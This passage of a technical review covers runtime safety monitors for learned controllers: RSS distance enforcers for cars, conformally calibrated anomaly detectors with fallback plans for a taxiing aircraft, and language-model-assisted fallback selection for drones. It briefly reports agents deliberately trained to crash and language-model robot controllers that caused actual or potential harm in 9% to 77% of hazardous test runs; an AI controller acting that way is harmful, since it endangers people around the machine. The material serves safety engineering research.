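| Worst-case distance | 0.08 km | 0 of 50 | 1.34 km |
| RSS distance | 0.89 km | 0 of 50 | 1.47 km |
| RSS distance, with speeding up | 1.44 km | 0 of 50 | 1.47 km |

With the worst-case distance, the base agent's car soon fell so far behind that it no longer detected a vehicle ahead. The enforcer then became inactive, and the agent, which drives poorly on an empty road, slowed to a stop. The third version avoided this by overriding about 40% of the agent's actions, which accounted for much of the improvement in distance.

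Across all configurations, including a three-lane highway, there were 210 crashes in 400 runs without the enforcer and one crash in 800 runs with it. Agents trained to crash caused 200 of the 210, and ordinary agents caused the other 10, in 200 runs. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that the enforcer can restrain a hostile controller, but weaker evidence of how much it would improve an ordinary one.

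The one crash with the enforcer came from an undetected vehicle. The simulator reports only the four closest vehicles ahead, and on the three-lane road these could all be in other lanes. The car in the agent's own lane appeared in the data only after the agent had overtaken another vehicle, and by then one decision per second was too slow to avoid a crash. With two decisions per second, there were no crashes in 100 runs of the same configuration, although the simulator could still leave out a car in the agent's lane. Bombarda and colleagues also note that the required distance can be longer than the simulator's reporting range.

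Before the tests, they used a model checker to verify that the version of the enforcer that includes speeding up always chooses to slow down when the gap is too short. This proves that the rule produces the intended decision, but not that the car will stop in time. They acknowledge that slow observations or abrupt changes in traffic can make a correct decision ineffective.

On average, the enforcer added at most 6.07 seconds of computing time per run. A run has about 200 decisions, so this is roughly 30 milliseconds per decision, well within the half second between decisions.

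### Braking before the brakes fail

A car may also lose the braking ability that the formula assumes. Some protection systems in electric vehicles switch off the power when they detect a fault, such as excessive voltage in a battery cell, and the car may then be unable to brake or steer as planned. Hoffmann and colleagues add a prediction of the time left before such a shutdown. Their monitor checks the RSS distance every 100 milliseconds and adjusts the car's response when a shutdown approaches.

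If the car cannot stop within the remaining time at its normal braking rate, it must brake harder. A car travelling at 10 m/s that normally brakes at 4 m/s² needs 2.5 seconds to stop. If it will lose its brakes in two seconds, it must brake at 5 m/s². If it has only one second, it would need to brake at 10 m/s². If that exceeds the permitted maximum, the car must try an evasive manoeuvre instead.

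In a CARLA simulation, a car was about to overtake, but a battery fault was going to shut it down one second later. With standard RSS, the car began to overtake, lost power and stopped outside its lane. With the prediction, it braked immediately and stopped in its lane before the shutdown. Hoffmann and colleagues report that the runtime checks used less than 1% of the computing platform's capacity.

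The simulation assumed a predictor that gave the right warning, so it tests only the response to a warning. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that a false warning would slow traffic without making it less safe. That holds if the driver behind keeps the RSS distance, but many drivers follow more closely.

### Parameters for a wet road

RSS is most persistently criticised for its fixed parameters. According to *VLM-CASE* (2026), Koopman and colleagues argued in 2019 that braking ability and road friction vary so much that fixed values will be either unsafe or too cautious. The paper also cites studies of real driving in which values based on average human behaviour were not cautious enough in bad conditions or efficient enough in good ones.

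For the two cars at 20 metres per second, gravity on a 5% downhill slope reduces both cars' deceleration by about 0.5 m/s², which increases the safe distance from 40.4 to about 46 metres. If a wet road instead reduces both cars' braking by a quarter, to 3 and 6 m/s², the safe distance grows to 50.4 metres. A car that kept to 40.4 metres on that road would hit the braking car ahead at almost 8 metres per second. This time the rear car would be to blame, because it could not brake at the required rate.

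The original paper partly anticipates this criticism. It allows different parameters for wet roads, ice and snow, and for human and automated drivers, and it leaves the values to regulation. Mobileye says that industry and standards bodies should agree on the values, probably with regulators' help. But values for wet roads are useful only if the car can tell that the road is wet, and the formula provides no way to do that.

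A learned model could supply this information. *VLM-CASE* uses a vision-language model to adapt the safety envelope to the driving context, because existing methods have no source of knowledge about the environment while the car is driving. *SafeCast* (2025) instead builds RSS parameters into the training of a model that forecasts other vehicles' movements. It sets some parameters by hand, such as a response time of 0.8 seconds on highways, and infers others, including acceleration and braking limits, from vehicles' past movements.

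Past movements show how hard a driver has braked so far, which may be much less than the car can manage in an emergency. Underestimating the car's braking limit would make a forecasting model less accurate, but in an enforcer it could cause a crash. If the software inferred a limit of 5 m/s² for the front car, the safe distance in the example would shrink from 40.4 to 25.4 metres. If the front car then braked at 8 m/s², the rear car would hit it at about 11 metres per second.

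One safeguard would be to let the learned model only lengthen the distance beyond a minimum that people have set. If it mistook a wet road for a dry one, the car would be no worse off than with fixed parameters, and the opposite mistake would only leave a larger gap. The inductive proof still does not cover the moment when the parameters change. A car following at 41 metres is at a safe distance while the model classifies the road as dry, but is more than nine metres too close as soon as the model reclassifies it as wet.

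## A taxiing aircraft with a calibrated anomaly detector

Rain can disable the perception system a controller depends on. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) simulated an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. A neural network estimates the aircraft's heading and distance from the centre line. The researchers trained the network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings. In each of 20 demonstration runs, rain began after 20 seconds, the estimates immediately became wrong, and the aircraft left the runway.

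*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a taxiing network that engineers at Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, deliberately trained only on morning images. Separate monitors estimated the aircraft's position from satellite positioning, conventional computer vision or inertial sensors, and the system then told the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids some unnecessary stops.

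Sinha and colleagues assume a harder case, in which only the camera network can locate the aircraft. When the network fails, only the speed measurement remains reliable.

### An error bound, two plans and a detector

The researchers first choose by hand how large an error the controller must tolerate. For the aircraft, they count perception as reliable if the estimated distance from the centre line is within 1.3 metres of the true distance and the estimated heading is within 7 degrees of the true heading. They count a larger error in either estimate as a perception fault.

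The controller uses model predictive control, so it plans several seconds ahead, executes the first command and then plans again. At each step, it computes a normal plan and a fallback plan. The fallback plan must be safe for every true position the error bound allows and must end in a recovery set. Both plans begin with the same command, so the aircraft can continue with either one afterwards. If the detector raises an alarm at the next step, the aircraft follows the fallback plan it already has. Black-Box Simplex also keeps a checked plan in reserve, but this controller's reserve plan must work without the camera.

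The policy that keeps the machine inside the recovery set may use only the measurements that still work, and it must succeed under any disturbance within a known limit. For the aircraft, the set is all states in which it is stopped on the runway, and the policy is to remain stopped.

Suppose the aircraft needs 15 metres to stop (an invented figure) and the runway's edge is 6 metres from the centre line. A heading error of 7 degrees could carry the aircraft 1.8 metres sideways while it brakes, and its position estimate could already be wrong by 1.3 metres. If the aircraft appears parallel to the centre line, the controller must therefore keep the aircraft's estimated distance from the line below about 2.9 metres. If the researchers doubled both error bounds, even an aircraft that appeared exactly on the line might leave the runway before stopping, so it would have to taxi more slowly. Smaller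 bounds would let the aircraft use more of the runway but trigger the fallback more often.

Sinha and colleagues also tested the planner on a simulated drone that had to fly across a road. The recovery set consisted of landed states on either side of the road. The drone kept a landing on the near side available, slowed down, and crossed only once it had a plan for landing on the far side. A comparison controller looked for a landing site only after vision failed, and its drone came down on the road. Both controllers received an exact signal when vision failed, so this experiment tests the planning but not the detector.

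The safety proof uses induction. If the aircraft has a valid fallback plan now, the rest of that plan followed by the recovery policy is a valid fallback plan at the next step. The aircraft therefore stays on the runway as long as the detector raises an alarm no later than the first perception fault. After an alarm, control never returns to the normal plan.

Later methods changed how the system obtains its fallback. In the delivery-drone work by Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, a language model chooses among several recovery sets. FORTRESS, the method in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), generates fallbacks during operation. According to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), FORTRESS accepts a new fallback if it is not close to a known failure state. This is more flexible than a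 recovery set, but it protects only against failures that resemble known ones.

### The rank rule

The aircraft's anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It learned from the same clear-morning images as the perception network, so it tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly. The reconstruction error is the anomaly score. Conformal prediction ranks such scores to set an alarm threshold.

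Limiting false alarms is the simpler case. Suppose engineers have one score from each of n uneventful runs, and the next uneventful run is exchangeable with them, meaning that shuffling all n + 1 runs would not change their joint distribution. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The probability that it is no higher than the k-th lowest old score is therefore k/(n + 1). To keep the false alarm rate at or below α, this probability must be at least 1 − α. The smallest rank that achieves this is

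k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The system raises an alarm when a score exceeds the k-th lowest old score.

For example, suppose nine uneventful runs had scores of 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.38 and 0.52.

| Permitted false alarm rate | (n + 1)(1 − α) | Rank | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | 7th | 0.31 |
| 20% | 8 | 8th | 0.38 |
| 15% | 8.5 | 9th | 0.52 |
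| 10% | 9 | 9th | 0.52 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 10th | None |

Nine runs are too few for a limit of 5%, because the threshold would have to be the tenth-lowest score. The smallest sufficient sample is 19 runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) has exactly 19 successful runs per task, so its threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) had only 12 to 14 successful runs from a real robot for calibration, which was too few to certify limits on false alarms together with targets for early detection in at least half of the trials.

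To limit missed detections, engineers rank the scores of recorded failures instead. If they set the threshold at the j-th lowest of n failure scores, a new failure scores below it with probability j/(n + 1). With 39 failures and a 5% limit, the threshold can be the second-lowest score. With fewer than 19 failures, only a monitor that always raises an alarm meets the limit.

Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, calibrated a warning for test pilots on 50 simulated manoeuvres in which sideways acceleration became excessive. The warning was meant to come a quarter of a second in advance, which leaves a pilot little time to react. On 500 test trajectories, the average miss rate stayed below the chosen maximum. Their learned score compared the predicted state with past safe and unsafe ones. A simpler score, the predicted sideways acceleration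 itself, gave fewer false alarms. If people can write down the limit that matters, a score based on it may therefore be a better input to the calibration than a learned one.

### From one prediction to a whole run

The rank rule covers one new score, but a monitor checks a new image at every step, so errors can accumulate over a run. Engineers also cannot calculate the error rate of a run from the rate per check, because successive images are not independent. *SentryVLA* (2026) therefore limits its guarantee to a single proposed action and does not claim that it holds for all actions in a trajectory at once.

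The solution to false alarms is to reduce each run to its highest score, as *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) does after smoothing the scores. A run has no alarm if its highest score is below the threshold, so one comparison covers the whole run.

Sinha and colleagues want to limit missed detections, so they use the score at the first perception fault:

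1. They record a run and compare the network's estimates with the aircraft's true position.
2. When the error first exceeds the bound, they note the anomaly score at that moment. Runs without a fault contribute no score.
3. They set the threshold by ranking the scores from all runs with a fault.

In operation, the monitor compares every score with this threshold. An alarm at or before the first fault is in time because the fallback plan is still valid. The guarantee therefore depends on only one comparison per run, the one at the first fault. Images within a run are related, but the runs are independent, so the rank rule applies. The other comparisons can add false alarms but not missed detections.

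The resulting bound on the probability of missing a fault is

δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV.

δ is the risk setting engineers choose, and n is the number of recorded faults. TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of faults in calibration and in service, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Engineers can compensate for the second term by choosing a smaller δ. With a 5% limit, they then need more than 19 recorded faults for a useful monitor.

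The third term is zero if the environment and the aircraft's controller are the same in calibration and in service. During calibration, a supervisor with access to the true position triggers the fallback at the first fault, so these runs are safe too. A simulator provides the true position, but on a real runway engineers would need a separate, very accurate way to measure it.

### Tests in the X-Plane simulator

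Sinha and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 100 runs in X-Plane 11, a photorealistic flight simulator, and tested it on 900 others. Each run had a one-in-three chance of a disturbance such as darkness, blur, rain or snow. Disturbances began after 13 to 19 seconds and reached full strength within five seconds. They ranged from barely noticeable to severe enough to leave almost no visibility.

The missed detection rate stayed below the calculated bound at every setting. The false alarm rate was near zero even with a 5% limit on misses. With a 10% limit, the aircraft never left the runway. For the runs that triggered the fallback, the researchers also simulated what would have happened without it. The aircraft would have failed in more than 80% of them.

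Up to a fifth of the stops were therefore unnecessary for keeping the aircraft on the runway. The false alarm rate can still be near zero because the researchers count an alarm as false only if no perception fault ever occurs. A stop counts as a correct detection if the network's error exceeds 1.3 metres, even if the aircraft would have stayed on the runway without it.

The safety record is better than the 90% guarantee, partly because the proof assumes that every run has a fault and that every missed fault leads to a violation. Only about 300 of the 900 test runs would have included a disturbance. With no failures in 300 such runs, the true failure rate could still be about 1%.

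Calibration used only 100 runs, while the training set had 40,000 images. Retraining the network on rain and snow might improve its estimates, but it would not provide a guarantee comparable to the one from calibration. Any later change to the perception network, the detector or the controller can change the scores, so it requires new calibration. In the classical Simplex architecture, the primary controller can change without a new safety proof.

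### A weak detector and an unrepresentative sample

The bound on missed detections holds even if the anomaly score is useless. If the score were random noise, engineers would have to set a threshold that 95% of all scores exceed to catch 95% of faults. The monitor would then stop the aircraft at the first check in about 95% of runs, whatever the weather. The calibration fixes the missed detection rate, and the quality of the detector determines how many false alarms it raises.

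Calibrating only on successful runs has the opposite weakness, since it limits false alarms but not missed detections. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that to limit missed detections too, engineers need failure data or assumptions about how conditions will change.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. If engineers set the threshold at the lowest of 19 failure scores, the expected miss rate is 5%. But there is a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) that all 19 scores are high enough to put the true miss rate above 10%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 5%, engineers would need 59 failures. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this stricter type of guarantee, which holds with a chosen confidence for the specific calibration set used.

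Another objection to the error bound is that the size of a taxiing network's error poorly predicts whether the aircraft will fail. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) found this for every threshold the researchers chose. A two-metre error may be harmless near the centre line, while a smaller one may be dangerous near the edge. In fallback-safe control, the planner keeps the aircraft far enough from the edge to tolerate any error within the bound, so the objection is more about unnecessary stops than about safety.

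The calibration runs must include the failures that will occur in service, in similar proportions. Suppose the monitor has a 10% limit on misses, but one in five faults in service has a cause absent from the calibration runs, such as a faded centre line on a clear morning. The total variation distance between the calibration and service distributions could then be 20 percentage points, which raises the bound from 10% to 30%. The autoencoder might reconstruct an image of the faded line well and raise no alarm. The planner would then keep using the wrong position, even to compute the fallback plan. Sinha and colleagues note that engineers cannot tightly bound the distance without further assumptions.

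Rain could also invalidate the fallback plan directly. The plan's guarantee, like that of the Simplex switching rule, holds only if the aircraft brakes as well as assumed, so the disturbance bound used in planning has to allow for a wet runway.

### Changes caused by the controller

A calibrated monitor can invalidate its own calibration by changing where the machine goes. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) reports this problem in another taxiing system. That system's network outputs a set of possible positions that should contain the true one with, for example, 95% probability. A shield allows only actions that are safe for every position in the set.

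The calibration data, however, came from an unshielded aircraft, and a shielded one visits different positions. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new data with the shield, recalibrating and repeating, but they leave open whether this would establish the guarantee. They also found that higher confidence produced larger sets, which more often left the aircraft "stuck" with no permitted action.

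*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids this dependence on the controller by estimating how often the network mistakes each true position for another. These probabilities do not depend on how often the aircraft visits each position, so a new controller leaves them unchanged. Rain can still change them, and the guarantee then holds only if the new values lie within the estimated intervals.

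They compared their shields with the conformal one in 200 simulated runs per setting, with up to 20 steps per run. At its safest setting, the conformal shield let the aircraft fail in 12.5% of runs and left it stuck in 85.5%, so only 2% succeeded. The interval shield had more failures (32%) but also more successes (22%). When they chose settings to maximize successes, the conformal shield reached 25%, and a shield that tracked the aircraft's likely position over time reached 38%. None of these results would be acceptable for a real aircraft. The interval shield's formal guarantee also weakens with each step. If each action is safe with a probability of at least 95%, the guaranteed probability that all 20 are safe is only 36%.

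### Calibration under new conditions

If engineers can bound how much conditions will change, they can add a safety margin. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) adds the largest amount that the change could shift scores to the threshold. For a threshold on failure scores, engineers would subtract that amount instead. For example, if scores could fall by 0.05, they would lower a threshold of 0.30 to 0.25.

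*When Environments Shift* (2026) describes a correction to use when the total variation distance has a known limit. To keep misses below 10% when the distance may be 5 percentage points, engineers calibrate for 5%, which requires at least 19 failures. If the distance may be 9 points, they must calibrate for 1% and need 99 failures. At 10 points or more, no useful threshold remains. In each case, engineers have to assume the limit because they cannot confirm it from the calibration data.

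If only the mix of conditions changes, engineers can reweight the old scores, as *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) does. Suppose a quarter of the calibration faults occurred in snow, but half will at a northern airport. Each snow fault then counts three times as much as each fault in other weather. This doesn't work if none of the calibration faults occurred in snow, because there are no snow scores to reweight.

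Engineers can also test whether the calibration is still valid. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) does this by placing a series of bets against the assumption that new data resemble the old. If the assumption is true, the bettor's money has at most a 1% chance of ever growing a hundredfold, so an alarm set at that point has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding falsely. The method adapts to mild changes by reweighting and raises an alarm when it cannot. But each bet multiplies the money by at most 1.5, so reaching a hundredfold takes at least 12 observations. With one check a second, an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second would travel 60 metres in those 12 seconds. The test is therefore better suited to showing an operator that a fleet needs recalibration than to stopping one aircraft in sudden rain.

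Another approach adjusts the threshold continually in response to recent errors. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) tested a standard version on simulated cruise control. The standard version kept 143 of 180 runs safe, compared with 144 for a fixed threshold. The paper's own adaptive filter kept 161 safe, but it has no guarantee for the complete system.

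Robots that attempt new tasks have the same problem. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates on familiar tasks and acknowledges that exchangeability holds only approximately on new ones. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) limits its guarantee to successful runs under familiar conditions and measures performance elsewhere by experiment. The calibrated-probing study with 12 to 14 successful runs also calculates a minimum share of alarms that should be correct. On new tasks, the actual share sometimes fell below this minimum because the robot failed more or less often than during calibration. Recalculating the minimum with the new tasks' failure rate removed most of these errors, but an operator learns that rate only after the robot has attempted the tasks.

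## A delivery drone whose fallback is chosen by a language model

The taxiing aircraft had only one fallback, stopping on the runway. A delivery drone that finds its landing pad on fire may have several, such as a field, a car park or a holding area, and the best one depends on what is happening on the ground. AESOP, an early design that Sinha and colleagues published in 2024, gives this choice to a large language model. The model can recognise semantic failures that nobody wrote a rule for, but it takes seconds to answer while the drone keeps moving. AESOP therefore checks every scene with a fast detector and calls the language model only when the detector raises an alarm.

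### Comparing a scene with past flights

An object detector turns the camera image into a list of phrases, such as "drone on the red box". An embedding model converts this list, together with a description of the drone's task, into a long vector of numbers called an embedding. Descriptions with similar meanings produce vectors that point in similar directions. Engineers store the embeddings e₁ to e_N of scenes from uneventful flights. A new scene with embedding e then has the anomaly score

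s(e) = −maxᵢ (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way. The score is therefore −1 for a scene that exactly matches a stored one, and it rises as the closest match gets worse. Most of the experiments use the five closest matches instead of one.

To set the threshold τ, engineers score each stored scene against all the others. (If they left it in the comparison, it would match itself and always score −1.) The threshold is the 95th percentile of these scores:

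τ = the smallest q for which at least 0.95N stored scenes score q or less.

With 1,000 stored scenes, τ is the 950th-lowest score. Suppose this is −0.85. A burning pad whose closest match has a cosine of 0.70 scores −0.70, which is above τ, so it raises an alarm.

This rule has no conformal guarantee, although Sinha and colleagues suggest adding one. It also allows many false alarms. At ten checks a second, a 5% false alarm rate would average one false alarm every two seconds, though they would come in clusters because successive scenes look alike. For tests on a real drone, the researchers instead chose a threshold that caught at least 90% of the anomalies they created by adding unfamiliar objects and obstructions to the scene.

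In a text-only test with 18,400 air-taxi scenes, a detector using MPNet, a small embedding model, was 93% accurate, while GPT-4 reasoning step by step was 86% accurate. Unlike GPT-4, the detector had a record of nearly every normal object in the test, and its accuracy fell when that record was less complete.

Errors in the object detector can undo this advantage. On simulated driving images with anomalies such as a stop sign pictured on a billboard, an anomaly detector using a larger embedding model caught 95% of anomalies with a 5% false alarm rate, but only once the researchers had corrected the object detector's output. With the raw output, its accuracy was at best 70%. Embedding the images directly, without the object detector, caught 86% of anomalies at the same false alarm rate. But on routes missing from the stored data, this method's false alarm rate rose to 57%, because image embeddings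 also respond to unfamiliar scenery.

### Keeping several landing sites within reach

At every step, AESOP's controller computes a normal plan and a set of recovery plans, each ending in a different recovery region that engineers defined by hand. As on the taxiing aircraft, all plans begin with the same command. The recovery plans also stay identical to one another for K steps, the longest time the language model should need to respond.

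After an alarm, the drone follows the shared part of the recovery plans, which usually means slowing down. Meanwhile, the language model receives a description of the scene and the list of available regions, and chooses whether the drone should continue or go to one of those regions. In one simulated flight, the detector reported an unidentified flying object at 2.5 seconds, the model's answer arrived at 3.8 seconds, and the drone diverted to a grass field.

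Theorem 1 assumes that the controller can find a valid set of plans at the start, including at least one recovery plan. T is the length of the plans in steps and must be greater than K. The theorem then guarantees three things:

- The drone never violates its limits on state (such as position and speed) or on commands.
- At least one recovery region is always within reach.
- If the language model chooses a region after an alarm at step t, the drone is in that region from step t + T + 1 onwards.

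The proof extends the induction used for the taxiing aircraft to several recovery plans. The plans are identical for the first K steps, so if the language model's answer arrives within that time, the drone can still reach the chosen region. In the simulation, plans covered 4 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds, so the drone would reach the region within 4.1 seconds of the alarm.

The theorem guarantees that the drone will reach the model's chosen fallback site on time, even if the choice is wrong. For example, it would still hold if the model sent the drone to a field where children are playing. The theorem also does not cover missed detections, such as a burning landing pad that raises no alarm.

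The planner also relies on the drone moving exactly as predicted, whereas the taxiing aircraft's planner allowed for bounded errors. In a real flight, the drone jumped upwards just before landing at its alternative site. The planner did not account for the way air pushes back near the ground, and the position-tracking system had a blind spot there.

### How often the language model is right

Sinha and colleagues tested the language models separately on text descriptions of anomalies an air taxi might meet. Some anomalies were dangerous, and others, such as a plane on a known flight path, were harmless. The models only had to decide whether to continue or take a fallback, so the test does not measure how often they would choose the right region.

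| Model | Fallback on dangerous anomalies | Fallback on harmless anomalies | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, step by step | 89% | 10% | 18.9 s |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 65% | 6% | not reported |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step by step | 82% | 28% | 3.1 s |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, immediate answer | 97% | 54% | not reported |

Errors in the two stages add up. If the detector caught 90% of dangerous scenes and GPT-4 chose a fallback in 89% of those, the drone would divert in only about 80% of dangerous scenes.

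### The assumed delay and the measured one

The researchers compared three planners in 500 simulated flights. In each flight, a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment, and the drone had to reach the recovery region that the language model chose. A planner that began looking for a path only after the model answered succeeded in 15% of flights. The planner from the taxiing aircraft succeeded in 23%. It kept recovery plans ready, but the drone flew on normally while the model was deciding, so the chosen region could be out of reach by the time the answer came. AESOP succeeded in 100% of flights.

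The theorem predicts this result as long as the answer arrives in time. Neither of the other planners reacted to the alarm itself, so the comparison does not show how much better AESOP is than a simple rule such as hovering after every alarm.

The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for the answer, based on another group's report of GPT-4's response time in a chat-style setup. When Sinha and colleagues queried GPT-4 from the type of computer the drone carries and had it reason step by step, it took 18.9 seconds on average. At 2.5 metres per second, the average speed in one simulated flight, a drone that did not slow down would travel less than 4 metres in 1.5 seconds and about 47 metres in 18.9 seconds.

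For the real flights, Sinha and colleagues used the faster GPT-3.5 Turbo. They sent it 500 queries and set K to 4.3 seconds, the 95th percentile of the response times. About one answer in 20 should therefore arrive too late for the theorem to apply. None did during the flights, but the algorithm has no rule for a late answer, and the researchers leave adding one to future work.

Thus, no model had both the best accuracy and a workable delay. GPT-3.5 Turbo missed 18% of dangerous anomalies in the air-taxi test and diverted unnecessarily for 28% of harmless ones. GPT-4 was more accurate, but its average response time exceeded the 10 seconds covered by the real drone's plans. If its response times were roughly normally distributed, the same 95% rule would require a K of about 25 seconds. A longer K can also slow the drone when nothing is wrong, because the recovery plans must share their first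 K steps at all times.

In the real flights, the drone diverted to a second landing site when another drone occupied the first, and to a holding area when both were occupied. When it detected an unfamiliar but harmless keyboard on the ground, it slowed, waited for the language model's answer and then landed normally. These flights show that the parts work together, but there were too few to estimate a failure rate.

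### Preparing fallbacks before the alarm

AESOP can send a drone only to places that people listed in advance. FORTRESS, the 2025 method in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, finds fallback locations during flight and does the slow reasoning before any alarm. Engineers still write general strategies, such as landing on an empty flat roof. A vision-language model then marks suitable roofs in the camera image, and the software stores their coordinates. A language model also lists ways the mission could go wrong, such as "high temperature" or "near human".

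FORTRESS uses embeddings to find dangerous places. A place x counts as dangerous if

1 − cos(eₓ, e_f) < Δ_f,

where eₓ is the embedding of the objects near x, e_f is the embedding of failure mode f, and Δ_f is a threshold. Engineers set the threshold so that few known safe scenes fall below it, which limits false alarms but not missed dangers. In a room under construction, the method classed a person and a ladder as safe separately, but a person on a ladder as a risk of "worker injury".

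A separate monitor has to raise the alarm. FORTRESS then searches for a path to a stored site that avoids obstacles and dangerous places, and tries other sites if it finds no path. On the drone's computer, checking for danger took about 0.01 seconds and planning a path took 1.3 seconds. The queries made before the alarm took 4 to 16 seconds each.

FORTRESS also comes with a theorem, which concerns the gap between a planned path and the path the drone actually flies. Suppose the drone strays at most η from its plan. The planner enlarges each required distance l to l + η′, where η′ is greater than η. The points along its path must also be close together, because a straight line between two safe points could still cut through a danger zone. Their spacing must be less than

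2√((η′ − η)² + 2(l + η)(η′ − η))

and less than the radius of the landing site minus η. For example, if the drone strays by up to 5 centimetres, the planner adds 10 centimetres, and the required distance is 10 centimetres, the points must be less than about 26 centimetres apart. The researchers' real drone used a spacing of 10 centimetres.

This theorem applies only once the planner has found a path. Unlike AESOP's theorem, it does not guarantee that a path exists. It also does not cover the drone's movement during planning, which takes 1.3 seconds, almost as long as AESOP's simulation allowed for the language model.

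In simulated flights over a city, FORTRESS produced a safe plan for landing on a roof more than 90% of the time. It failed only when something dangerous occupied every roof. The researchers compared it with modified versions of two other methods, AESOP and Safe-Lang, which used the same stored sites and planner. The modified AESOP avoided physical obstacles but planned landings near a fire engine or a rooftop party. Instead of learning from people what to avoid, the modified Safe-Lang kept 4 metres away from every detected object, and it often found no plan. The comparison tests how well each method recognises dangerous places, but not AESOP's way of keeping options open while it waits.

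The researchers also measured balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of dangerous and safe scenes classified correctly. With the best embedding model for each dataset, FORTRESS scored 0.97 for boats, 0.90 for cars and 0.90 for a four-legged robot. Asking the language model o3-mini directly gave 0.83, 0.83 and 0.87. But the best embedding model was different for each dataset. The one that scored 0.97 for boats scored only 0.73 for the robot and detected 59% of its dangerous scenes. Engineers would therefore have to test embedding models for each new robot, using examples of danger that they may not have.

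### Newer models and the wait for an answer

Newer models have not removed the delay. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues adapted AESOP's detector for a small boat and measured how long vision-language models took to assess a hazard (*Foundation models on the bridge*, 2025). Cai, Wu and colleagues object that AESOP makes the drone wait, and they run a very small model on the drone itself (*Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation*, 2026). Zhu, Zhao and colleagues check the actions of robot arms (*LEASH*, 2026). *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) uses a language model to plan for simulated lunar robots.

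| Source | Model | Task | Typical response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | GPT-4, step by step | Judge an anomaly | 18.9 s |
| Christensen and colleagues | GPT-5, high reasoning effort | Assess a hazard and choose a path | 59.2 s |
| Christensen and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Assess a hazard and choose a path | 5.7 s |
| Cai and colleagues | GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | Describe an obstacle in a fixed format | 2.4 s |
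| Cai and colleagues | Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), on board | Describe an obstacle in a fixed format | 0.8 s |
| *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Answer a question about a camera image | 18.5 s |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-6 Luna | Judge a task or action | about 20 s |

The table shows that some calls to 2026 models take as long as GPT-4 did in 2024. It does not rank the models, because the tasks and computers differ. The lunar study stopped its mission clock during every call, so its mission times exclude the delay.

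A poor connection can matter more than the model. Cai and colleagues calculate that sending one image over their field radio would take about 8 seconds. AESOP sends only a short text, which needs far less bandwidth but leaves out anything the object detector missed.

Running the model on board avoids relying on a radio link, but the model has to be small. In a drone simulation in *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026), a model with 11 billion parameters took more than 31 seconds on average, while one with 1.8 billion was fast enough to complete 80% of missions. Small models can also make a drone less reliable. In simulated landings among moving people, Cai and colleagues' drone succeeded 34% of the time without a language model and 6% with one. Success rose to 96% once the software gave the model relevant safety notes and restricted the format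 of its answers. The model sets only how much room the planner must leave around each type of object, not the manoeuvre itself, and the software stores the result for reuse.

Other designs reduce the number of slow calls or shorten the answer. *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing* (2026) first uses a small vision model to discard clearly unsuitable sites. In *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026), a vision-language model works out the cause of a disturbance afterwards and adds it to a library that the fast detector searches, so this helps only from the second encounter onwards. Zhu and colleagues replaced GPT-6 Luna with a "decision model", which returns a score or a choice instead of written reasoning. Their checks reduced harm for all six language models they tested as robot controllers. Without the checks, 9% to 77% of runs on tasks designed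 to be hazardous ended in actual or potential harm, depending on the model and setting.

None of these studies repeats the air-taxi test, so they do not show how much newer models would improve on GPT-4's 89% and 10%. The boat experiment tests the choice of a specific fallback, which the air-taxi test left out. The model receives up to 15 numbered paths across open water and must pick one or hold position. If its answer does not arrive in time, the boat holds position, and an operator can take over at any moment.

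At least eleven people rated the options in each of 40 harbour scenes. The best configuration took the majority of three answers from GPT-5 at low reasoning effort. In 68% of scenes it chose an option the raters considered acceptable, and it took about 16 seconds to respond. Always holding position was acceptable in 45% of scenes and always taking the path furthest to the right in 50%, although with only 40 scenes the confidence intervals overlap.

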